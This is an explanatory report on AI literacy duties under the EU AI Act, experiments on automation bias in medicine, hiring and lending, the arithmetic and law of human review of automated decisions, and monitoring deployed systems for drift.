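The people who build a system can change the most, because each of their choices affects every case. The designers of the hospital algorithm would have needed to know that spending is a poor measure of illness to choose a better label. The builders of a lender's model would have to learn not to evaluate it only on customers the lender accepted.

Knowing more does not give people a motive to decide differently, though. The lender with a limit of 0.10 may know that most applicants at 0.12 would repay and still refuse them because refusing is more profitable.

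A loan officer who reviews refusals would have to learn which of the system's estimates to doubt. The applicant's income record may be out of date, for example, or the lender may have little experience with people in the applicant's line of work. A general course on machine learning will not teach the officer to spot those files. The officer also needs time to read them and permission to overrule the system, which no course provides.

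An applicant would have to learn that software made the decision, what data it used and where to send a correction or complaint. Knowing this could help the applicant correct a wrong income figure, but not change the limit. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes affected people, but the training duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate or use AI on an organisation's behalf, such as contractors. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the duty, *AI Literacy*, Article 4 protects affected people indirectly, by helping staff apply the rest of the Act. People the duty doesn't cover have to rely on schools and public courses.

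### Article 4 before and after July 2026

The *EU AI Act* originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among these people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty from companies. The Commission and the member states would have had to foster AI literacy instead, according to *EU Digital Omnibus*, a summary of the proposals by the law firm Linklaters.

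Lawmakers kept the duty but weakened it. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level of it in any individual. The Legal 500 describes this as an obligation of means rather than result. A bank breaches the duty if it does nothing, but it may comply by putting its loan officers through a suitable course, even if they learn little from it.

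The European Union explains in the amendment's recitals that a stringent duty did not suit every type of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. Article 4 applied both to a hospital that used diagnostic software and to a small firm whose employees wrote advertisements with ChatGPT. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the result as pragmatic, although AI Campus offers courses that help organisations comply and so had an interest in the duty's survival.

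The old duty was already lenient, since it required only a company's best efforts and the European Commission had said that companies did not need to measure what employees knew. But after a bad decision, an authority could have argued that the staff knew too little. A company can now answer that it trained them and promised no particular result. Authorities never had the chance to argue that staff knowledge was insufficient under the old wording, because it lapsed six days before their enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

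### Fines and training records

Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) points out that the Act sets no specific fine for a breach of Article 4. But Article 99, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces as amended, requires member states to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act. These may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. A bank that neglects to train its staff therefore faces whatever penalties its own country's law provides.

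The amendment goes further for systems that only the AI Office supervises, letting the Office fine a company for infringing any applicable provision, even one missing from the Act's main list of finable duties, up to the usual maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover. Read literally, this means a developer could face that fine for failing to train the staff who run a chatbot built on its own model. A bank with untrained loan officers might receive only a warning, if that is all its national law provides. Before the amendment, the European Commission had left Article 4 entirely to national authorities.

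The Commission also said that a penalty would be more likely if there was proof that poor training had led to an incident. Germany's responsible authority, the federal network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, took on its AI Act role on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Its guidance page, *AI literacy*, similarly warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it results in harm. The duty is therefore most likely to matter after something has gone visibly wrong, but some errors, such as unnecessary loan refusals, rarely come to light.

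Authorities ask for modest records of training. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends noting the type, content and duration of training and who took part, and regularly evaluating whether the training met its objectives. It does not require certificates, standardised courses or an AI officer. The European Commission considered an internal record sufficient. It has published more than 40 examples of literacy programmes, but according to its *AI talent, skills and literacy*, copying one does not create a presumption of compliance.

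### Trained physicians and wrong advice

The best argument for education is that the other measures depend on it. Data Protection Report says literacy is more important for a person who checks a system's output, because genuine oversight requires understanding the system. Auditors need to know which tests to run, and the people who monitor a system need to know what its figures leave out. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will also require deployers to adequately train the staff who oversee those systems.

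All of this supports the claim that competent people are necessary, but it does not show whether courses produce them. Some of the more careful experiments on that question come from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources.

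The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the model's unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive a version with deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Three assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received the errors. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

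These averages include three cases in which the second group also received sound advice. If the errors lowered performance only in the other three cases, the unadjusted drop in those cases was about 23 points in reasoning and 29 in first-choice diagnosis. Consulting the model and following its advice were both optional.

The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, after 20 hours of relevant training. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it reduced that tendency. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25. No group worked without AI, so the trial also cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. ChatGPT-4o is an old model now, but newer models still make mistakes, and physicians get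 less practice at catching mistakes that are rare.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to a course or no course, then give both groups the same mixture of good and bad advice. Some evidence suggests that training helps people benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that in one randomised study, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. It adds that other recent work points to stronger benefits when physicians also receive AI-literacy training or work more collaboratively with the model. Those benefits could come from using the model more skilfully, and we could not infer from them how people respond when it is wrong.

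Medical schools have begun to teach students about AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. The paper calls the evidence on automation bias at this stage of training limited.

### Years of experience

Knowing the subject may protect people better than knowing about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

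| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When a suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still erred more than half the time. Researchers cannot assign experience at random, so part of the gap may come from who stays in the profession. But if years of reading mammograms provide only this much protection, a short course on AI is unlikely to provide more. The researchers made almost a third of the later suggestions wrong, so the figures do not show how often radiologists err with a real product.

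### Suspicion has a cost

A course that simply taught people to distrust AI would help them reject bad advice, but they would also reject good advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both effects. In the study, 46 physicians answered a total of 736 cases, first unaided and then with a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the model's answers helped them on average.

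The model's answers came with citations, and the physicians judged whether the sources supported each answer. When they judged that no source did, physicians who were initially wrong adopted the model's correct answer 34% of the time, and those who were initially right resisted its wrong answer 92% of the time. When they judged that at least one source supported the answer, they adopted correct answers 77% of the time but resisted wrong ones only 35% of the time.

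These figures can be used to estimate roughly when suspicion helps physicians. Among disagreements in which either the physician or the model is right, let x be the share in which the model is right. Trusting physicians, who behave as they did with supported answers, are correct in 0.77x + 0.35(1 − x) of these cases. Suspicious physicians, who behave as they did with unsupported answers, are correct in 0.34x + 0.92(1 − x). The two are equal when x is 0.57, and suspicion helps when x is lower. If the model is right in 80% of disagreements, trusting physicians get about 69% right and suspicious ones 46%. If it is right in 40%, trusting physicians get 52% right and suspicious ones 69%.

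General suspicion therefore improves decisions only when the model is fairly poor. With a better model, a useful course has to teach people to tell good advice from bad, which is much harder. Such a course might teach people to check sources, but physicians who found a supporting source were also much more likely to accept a wrong answer. This does not prove that the citations misled them, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

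### Changing the screen

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, kept the training but changed what physicians saw. It tested 72 physicians on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious deliberate errors in three of the cases. Participants needed at least 10 hours of structured training on a language model, including practice in writing instructions and evaluating the output, according to DecenTrialz's registry entry of the same title.

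The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, they were also shown a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, which came from averaging the judgements of three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

The gain came on top of the training, so a change to the software achieved some of the improvement that the course had not. The display helped the physicians tell good advice from bad in each case. However, errors that researchers plant deliberately may be easier for other models to spot than a model's own mistakes. If all four models had learned the same mistake from similar training data, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis, and the physicians would again need their own knowledge to catch it.

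For an employer, an on-screen warning has a practical advantage over a training course because it appears in every case, even when staff are tired or have forgotten their training. But somebody has to choose the warning, test it and notice when it stops working, so competent builders are still needed.

### Attendance and competence

An inspector can verify attendance in minutes. The file lists the course, date, length and participants, and asking one of the participants would fairly easily expose a false entry. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's note on the original duty, describes AI literacy as including the ability to question outputs, recognise limitations and act responsibly, which an attendance list doesn't show. The physicians in the Pakistan trial would have had excellent training files, with 20 hours of relevant content each,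 but they still did markedly worse when the advice was wrong.

Watching people do their ordinary work is also an unreliable test. The least and most experienced radiologists differed by less than three percentage points when the suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when the suggestions were wrong. If a system is usually right, a manager who samples everyday decisions will mostly see people agreeing with it, which makes everyone look competent.

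A bank could instead copy the physicians' trials by planting errors in its loan officers' work and counting how often the officers notice them. For example, it could change an income figure in a test file, or alter the risk estimate for a past customer whose repayment record it has.

The test would also need many planted errors. If an officer catches seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the officer's true catch rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so the officer could be poor or excellent. Catching 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between about 60% and 79%. Planting a hundred errors for each officer would take a lot of working time, so a bank would probably have to test its officers as a group and repeat the test whenever the software changed significantly.

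Article 4 does not require any of this, and a bank has a reason not to do it voluntarily. If the test shows that its officers miss half the errors, the result will be in the bank's files when a harmed customer or an authority asks what the bank knew. An attendance list is cheaper to produce and does not create that risk.

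## Can a human overseer catch a wrong decision?

Human oversight, in which a person can understand, override or stop a system, improves decisions only if the person corrects more errors than they add. Even a well-trained loan officer reviewing a system's refusals has to find a few wrong ones among many right ones, and will sometimes overturn a right one by mistake.

### Before, during or after the decision

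A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, as when an officer signs every refusal letter. A person can instead supervise a running system and intervene when something looks wrong, or review a decision after the affected person appeals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common labels "in the loop" for approving each decision and "on the loop" for intervening in exceptional cases. A person "over the loop" reviews only the system's overall performance, which works for very large numbers of decisions but reveals harm to individuals late.

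Approving every decision takes the most labour. An officer who signs 400 letters in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and if the officer doesn't open the files, the system is still making the decisions.

Supervision takes less labour but requires someone to stay alert while nothing happens. In 2018 a self-driving test car in the United States killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in such a crash. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and it alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, which is too little time for anyone to take over.

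Having a human review only the decisions that people appeal costs the least, because most people never appeal. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that this puts the burden of requesting a review on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to do so. Even a successful appeal can come too late, for example when someone needed a payment that month.

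### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk effectively.

- Causal power means that the person can change the system or its effects. A loan officer has it if an override produces a loan, but not if the bank ignores overrides by default.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. The officer must be able to discover that an income figure is out of date, and must know what an override will do.
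- Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out. An exhausted officer may lack it, and so may a supervisor whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. An officer whose bonus depends on a low default rate may recognise a wrong refusal and let it stand.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An employer who gives an overseer no time or information therefore can't fairly blame the overseer for missing a wrong decision. Overseers seem to feel this too. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how people felt, and doesn't show whether feeling less responsible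 makes them do the job worse.

Some well-meant rules weaken these conditions. If an officer must write a report after every override but not after every agreement, agreeing is easier, even when the officer has doubts. A manager who counts completed files per hour has a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues also warn about conflicting roles. For example, a personnel manager may have to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the ranking used to identify them.

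The four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. An organisation that is satisfied that its officers have all four still has to count errors to find out whether the officers improve the decisions.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects half of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 5% of the 980 right ones. The review removes 10 errors but adds 49, raising the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 59.

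In general, let e be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and m the share of right decisions the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if c × e is greater than m × (1 − e), so m must be below c × e/(1 − e). In the example, m must be below 0.5 × 0.02/0.98, or about 1%.

| System's errors per 1,000 decisions | Share the reviewer corrects | Review helps if mistaken overrides stay below |
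|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 90% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 300 | 50% | 21.4% |

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it, because even a reviewer who catches most of the errors may overturn more right decisions than wrong ones. For example, if a system got 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrected 90% of the wrong decisions but overturned 5% of the right ones, 51 would be wrong after review.

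This count treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. If a missed error does at least five times as much harm as a mistaken override, the first reviewer is worth having, because correcting 10 errors outweighs adding 49. That might be true of a system that decides which patients need an urgent scan, where a mistaken override means an unnecessary appointment.

The same reviewer can reduce errors by looking at fewer cases. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 people appeal, and 10 of them are right to. The reviewer corrects 5 of those 10 decisions and wrongly overturns 5% of the 40 correct ones, or 2, so total errors fall from 20 to 17. Appeals help because wrong decisions make up 20% of the reviewed cases instead of 2%, but they don't help the 10 wronged people who didn't appeal.

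### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The example assumes that the reviewer's judgement is independent of the system's output. Experiments in hiring show that this assumption can be far from true.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to screen job applicants. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were similarly qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore had to choose more men from one racial group than the other.

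Everyone began without AI and then saw recommendations with different degrees of bias. The researchers set the moderate bias to match the bias they had measured in real language models ranking résumés. The severe version recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations that favoured White candidates | Participants' probability of choosing mostly White candidates |
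|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Some who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still followed them, depending on whom the bias favoured. Hiring experience made no clear difference, though this analysis was exploratory.

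The participants were not professional recruiters, and no real jobs were at stake. The candidates were also equally good by design, so a participant who used the recommendation to break a tie made no identifiable mistake in that round. The discrimination is visible only across many rounds. A conscientious reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time may therefore have nothing to correct, even if the system is badly biased.

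Organisations can respond by having someone else look across cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system in which one program transcribes interviews, making more errors for some applicants than for others, and a second program evaluates the transcripts. An overseer on the spot can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant independently, but must report doing so. A "systemic" overseer receives these reports and can stop the evaluation program altogether.

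The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were volunteers who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

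A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that did. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but the group still followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair model's.

Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when they had advice from the fair model, and they discriminated against women when they had advice from the generic model, which strongly favoured men.

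Yet even when a model clearly graded one applicant higher, these professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is good. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

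The two experiments seem to conflict, since Wilson's participants copied the AI and Gaudeul's often ignored it. Differences in design may explain much of this, because Wilson's participants chose between equally qualified candidates and Gaudeul's chose between applicants who differed. But participants in neither experiment rejected biased advice more readily than unbiased advice, except when the bias was extreme. As with the suspicious physicians, a general willingness to disagree with the AI is not enough to catch its wrong decisions.

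### When review helps

Some human reviewers make better decisions than the system they review. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges followed the Public Safety Assessment, an American score that informs pretrial release decisions, 70% of the time. In a 2025 study it cites, some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. A model given additional information became better at predicting those judges' decisions and worse at predicting the other judges' decisions. This suggests that the better judges were using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

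Overseers who are free to use such facts can also act on prejudice. *Man and machine* describes sentencing research in which a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in jail. But he also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

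Reviewers also do better when a system shows them where to look. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court cases that a creditor can win because the defendant never replied, though someone still has to check that the paperwork proves the debt. An AI assistant that cited the documents raised reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by over 25%, which shows that faster review need not be less accurate. But the assistant was helping people check a creditor's claim, so the result doesn't show that people can correct the software's own decisions.

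It also matters when the overseer sees the AI's output, because a person who sees a risk score first tends to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues describe evidence that making people think about the case before they decide partly counters this effect, though people like the system less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared members of the United States Military Academy with the general public, had participants make their own identification before they saw the AI's suggestion. Participants switched to a wrong suggestion 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates are low compared with the hiring results, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the order alone. The experiment also measured only how often people followed bad advice, so it doesn't show how often they miss problems because the AI didn't flag them.

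Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If a bank's software lets an officer confirm a refusal with one click but requires a form for an approval, the officer will be more likely to accept a wrong refusal.

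Reviewers also check less carefully when they expect fewer errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafted briefs, 30% of which were wrong. When told the true rate, they checked the facts at least once in all 40 reviews. When told that the rate was 3%, they made no such checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. The paper compares some of its findings with the behaviour of language models that act as judges, so the percentages may not apply to loan officers. Still, a software firm that exaggerates its product's accuracy could weaken the review meant to catch the product's errors.

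Finally, a system can send people only the cases where they are likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This makes joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. As with appeals in the arithmetic above, it works because errors are more common among the cases that reach the reviewer. Its weakness is that no person reviews the case when the system proposes a single answer that is wrong.

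### What the law asks of the reviewer

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the evidence does not support any of these approaches, and that promising human review makes it easier to adopt faulty systems and to blame front-line staff when those systems fail.

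The best-known rule of the first kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception applies, they can usually ask for human intervention. Article 22 already protects loan and job applicants, while the AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet.

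Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an obvious way for companies to avoid it is to have an employee click "confirm". To prevent this, European regulators said in 2018 that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the British regulator said that Article 22 still applies to a decision that someone has merely "rubber-stamped".

Two court rulings in 2023 narrowed the gap further. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. SCHUFA could say it only supplied a number, while the lender could say its own staff made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A firm therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by calling its output a recommendation. The meaning of "strongly" is still open to argument, and a record of how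 often the lender departs from the score would be useful evidence.

The second ruling came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, after the ride-hailing company Uber closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not convinced that this review was much more than symbolic, so it treated the closures as automated decisions. The drivers did not have to prove how Uber had handled their cases, which would have been nearly impossible for them.

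The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further for people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Overseers need the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. Workers can ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. These rules address causal power and fitting intentions quite directly, but an overseer with full authority and a protected job can still defer to the system's output.

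Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including, from December 2027, those for credit and recruitment. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system.

The Act's oversight rules mostly require the provider to make oversight possible. The deployer, whose staff do the reviewing, must follow the provider's instructions, including any oversight measures they specify, and assign the work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions say only that a qualified person should review refusals, a bank could comply by giving one qualified officer 400 files a day, unless an authority convinced a court that the officer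 lacked support. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, proposed a stricter rule while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. Organisations would have to test whether human oversight prevents harm, and could not rely on oversight that failed the test. Green would require government agencies to publish evidence that their reviewers improve decisions, and to win public approval before using an algorithm. Such tests would take time and money, and a laboratory result might not hold in a busy office. But under the present rules, a bank can appoint a reviewer without knowing whether this will increase or reduce errors.

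### Telling real review from a rubber stamp

An inspector visiting the bank can start by checking how long the officer spent on each case. If the files take five minutes to read and the log shows 20 seconds, the officer didn't read them. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the officer reviewed the case properly. Wilson's participants had about a minute for each qualified résumé, and those in the final analysis had paid enough attention to reject the unqualified candidate, yet they reproduced the AI's bias. A log of which documents the officer opened is better evidence than the time spent, because a file can stay on the screen while the officer is away.

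The override rate is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. If 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 2%. Someone who overrides 20 files at random has the same rate, but on average corrects 0.4 errors and adds 19.6, leaving about 39. The reviewer who left 59 wrong decisions has an override rate of 5.9%, which might look like a sign of independence. A rate of zero over thousands of decisions is suspicious unless the system is almost perfect. Any other rate needs a closer look. If inspectors rewarded a particular rate, managers would tell their staff to reach it.

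Checking whether the overrides were right is more informative. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants whom the system refused with an estimated default risk of 0.12. The system's estimates imply 24 defaults. If only 10 of these borrowers default, either the officers chose well or the system overestimates risk for everyone at that level. Approving a random sample of applicants at that level would show which. But the results take months, and they don't show whether officers were right to uphold the other refusals.

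The bank could also ask officers to record a provisional decision before the software reveals its own. An inspector could then count how often the two differed and how often the officer switched to the software's decision. This record would distinguish an officer who disagrees in 8% of cases but switches every time from one who never opens a file, although both have an override rate of zero. It would also show whether the officer's provisional decisions were any good. However, officers would have to do the work of deciding every case, which the bank may have bought the software to avoid.

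Planted errors test directly whether reviewers notice mistakes, but a reliable result requires many of them. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted defects can overstate how many real ones people find. People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, so a test in which one file in ten is wrong may make reviewers look more accurate than they are on an ordinary day, when one in fifty is wrong. The test also needs to count how often reviewers override correct decisions, which matters as much as how often they miss wrong ones.

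A bank might decide that its system is good enough to need no human reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for how much evidence that claim needs. If the bank would accept an error rate of q, it should check about 3/q decisions of that kind and find no errors. For a rate of 1%, that means about 300 decisions with no errors. The rule is hard to apply to loan refusals, because the bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

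The company has to create and keep all of these records before anyone can inspect them. The Amsterdam ruling gives it a reason to do so, because a company that claims a human took the decision may have to convince a court. A log of opened files and provisional decisions would be much more persuasive than a signature.

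## What can monitoring a system in use detect?

Monitoring means collecting data about a system in use and checking that data for signs of trouble. An analyst who counts loan refusals can see that they have doubled since March, which a loan officer reading one file at a time cannot. Monitoring is good at finding failures that change something the organisation already measures. It does much worse when the outcome of a decision becomes known late or not at all.

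### From log to report

Monitoring starts with logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. For each application, the lender's log might hold the inputs, the model's version number, the estimated risk, the cut-off, the decision and any override by an officer. An analyst would need the version number to tell whether a batch of odd refusals came before or after an update.

The lender turns the log into indicators, such as the share of applications refused each week, and compares them with a baseline of values from a period when the system worked acceptably. Software raises an alert when an indicator moves too far from its baseline. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* describes similar guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, in which a monitoring system captures and logs indicators, sends automatic alerts and displays the results to the people in charge.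 The guidance also includes regular accuracy tests, partly because training data become outdated.

Suppose a lender's refusals jump from 20% to 60% overnight. An analyst checks the log and finds that a new application form sends monthly income to a model designed for annual income. The lender restores the old form, which protects future applicants. To help people it has already refused, it must also find them in the log and run their applications again. If the harm is serious enough, the law may require a report to an authority.

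Someone has to decide how large a change triggers an alert. If a lender checks 20 indicators every week, and chance alone would push each one past its limit 5% of the time, the lender will get one false alarm a week on average. Analysts who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully. A higher limit reduces false alarms, but real problems then take longer to detect.

### Drift

Drift is a change in the conditions a model works under. For inputs x and outcome y, the probability of seeing them together is P(x) × P(y | x). Input drift is a change in P(x), the mix of cases that arrive. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcomes.

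If a lender advertises at universities, more students apply, which is input drift. The lender's model may be less accurate for students if few were in its training data, but the lender can see the new mix of applicants immediately.

A common measure of input drift is the population stability index, which sorts cases into bands and adds up (a − b) × ln(a/b) across them, where b is a band's share of cases in the baseline and a is its share now. Suppose a lender refuses every applicant with an estimated risk above 0.10. In the baseline, 50% of applicants had a risk below 0.05, 30% were between 0.05 and 0.10, and 20% were above 0.10. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is about 0.06, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable. But refusals have risen by half, which a direct count would have shown.

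Concept drift is harder to detect. If a large local employer closes, applicants may default more often than last year's applicants with the same recorded incomes and payment histories. The inputs and estimated risks still look normal, so the lender learns of the change only when borrowers stop paying.

### How long the lender has to wait

Suppose 2% of the loans the lender approves normally default, and the true rate rises to 3%. To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the lender needs roughly this many loans with known outcomes in each period:

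n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Change in the default rate | Loans needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 2% to 2.5% | about 13,800 |
| From 2% to 3% | about 3,800 |
| From 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |

A lender that approves 950 loans a month needs four months to make 3,800 loans. If a default can take a year to appear, the lender will have the full results 16 months after the change. By then it will have made 15,200 loans, with about 150 more defaults than before. Each default leaves the lender 1,000 worse off than a repaid loan, because it loses 900 instead of gaining 100, so the delay costs about 150,000.

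The lender can get an earlier warning from a proxy, such as a missed first payment. If missed first payments rise from 6% to 9%, the lender could detect the change from about 1,200 loans, within three months. But some people miss a payment because they changed banks, so the lender would have to check from time to time that missed first payments still predict defaults.

### Failures that stay hidden

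Monitoring finds sudden technical faults fastest, including missing data, wrong units and software that stops responding. It can also quickly show a jump in refusals or in how often officers override the system. Detecting these changes does not require knowing whether any single decision was right.

Wrong refusals leave no such evidence. To check the estimate for applicants rated at a risk of 0.12, the lender has to approve some of them. If their true risk were only 0.07, approving about 290 at random would give the lender an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the estimate is correct, the lender loses an average of 20 per loan, or about 5,800 in total. This is much cheaper than Monedo's experiment, which approved applicants at every level of risk, but the lender learns only about people near the cut-off.

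A change that affects a small group is also hard to detect. If one group receives 5% of the lender's 950 monthly loans, the lender needs almost seven years to collect data on 3,800 loans to that group. The lender can miss a gradual change if it compares each month with the one before. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1% would take more than 300,000 loans a month, even though ten such rises in a row would bring the rate to 3%. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it becomes outdated when the lender deliberately changes its business.

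Monitoring also cannot detect a fault present from the start if the baseline contains the same fault. An alert on the hospital algorithm's forecasting errors would not have gone off, because the algorithm forecast costs accurately. The bias came from using cost as a proxy for illness.

### Monitoring duties in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would lose the inputs and scores for many loans before the borrowers defaulted. Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

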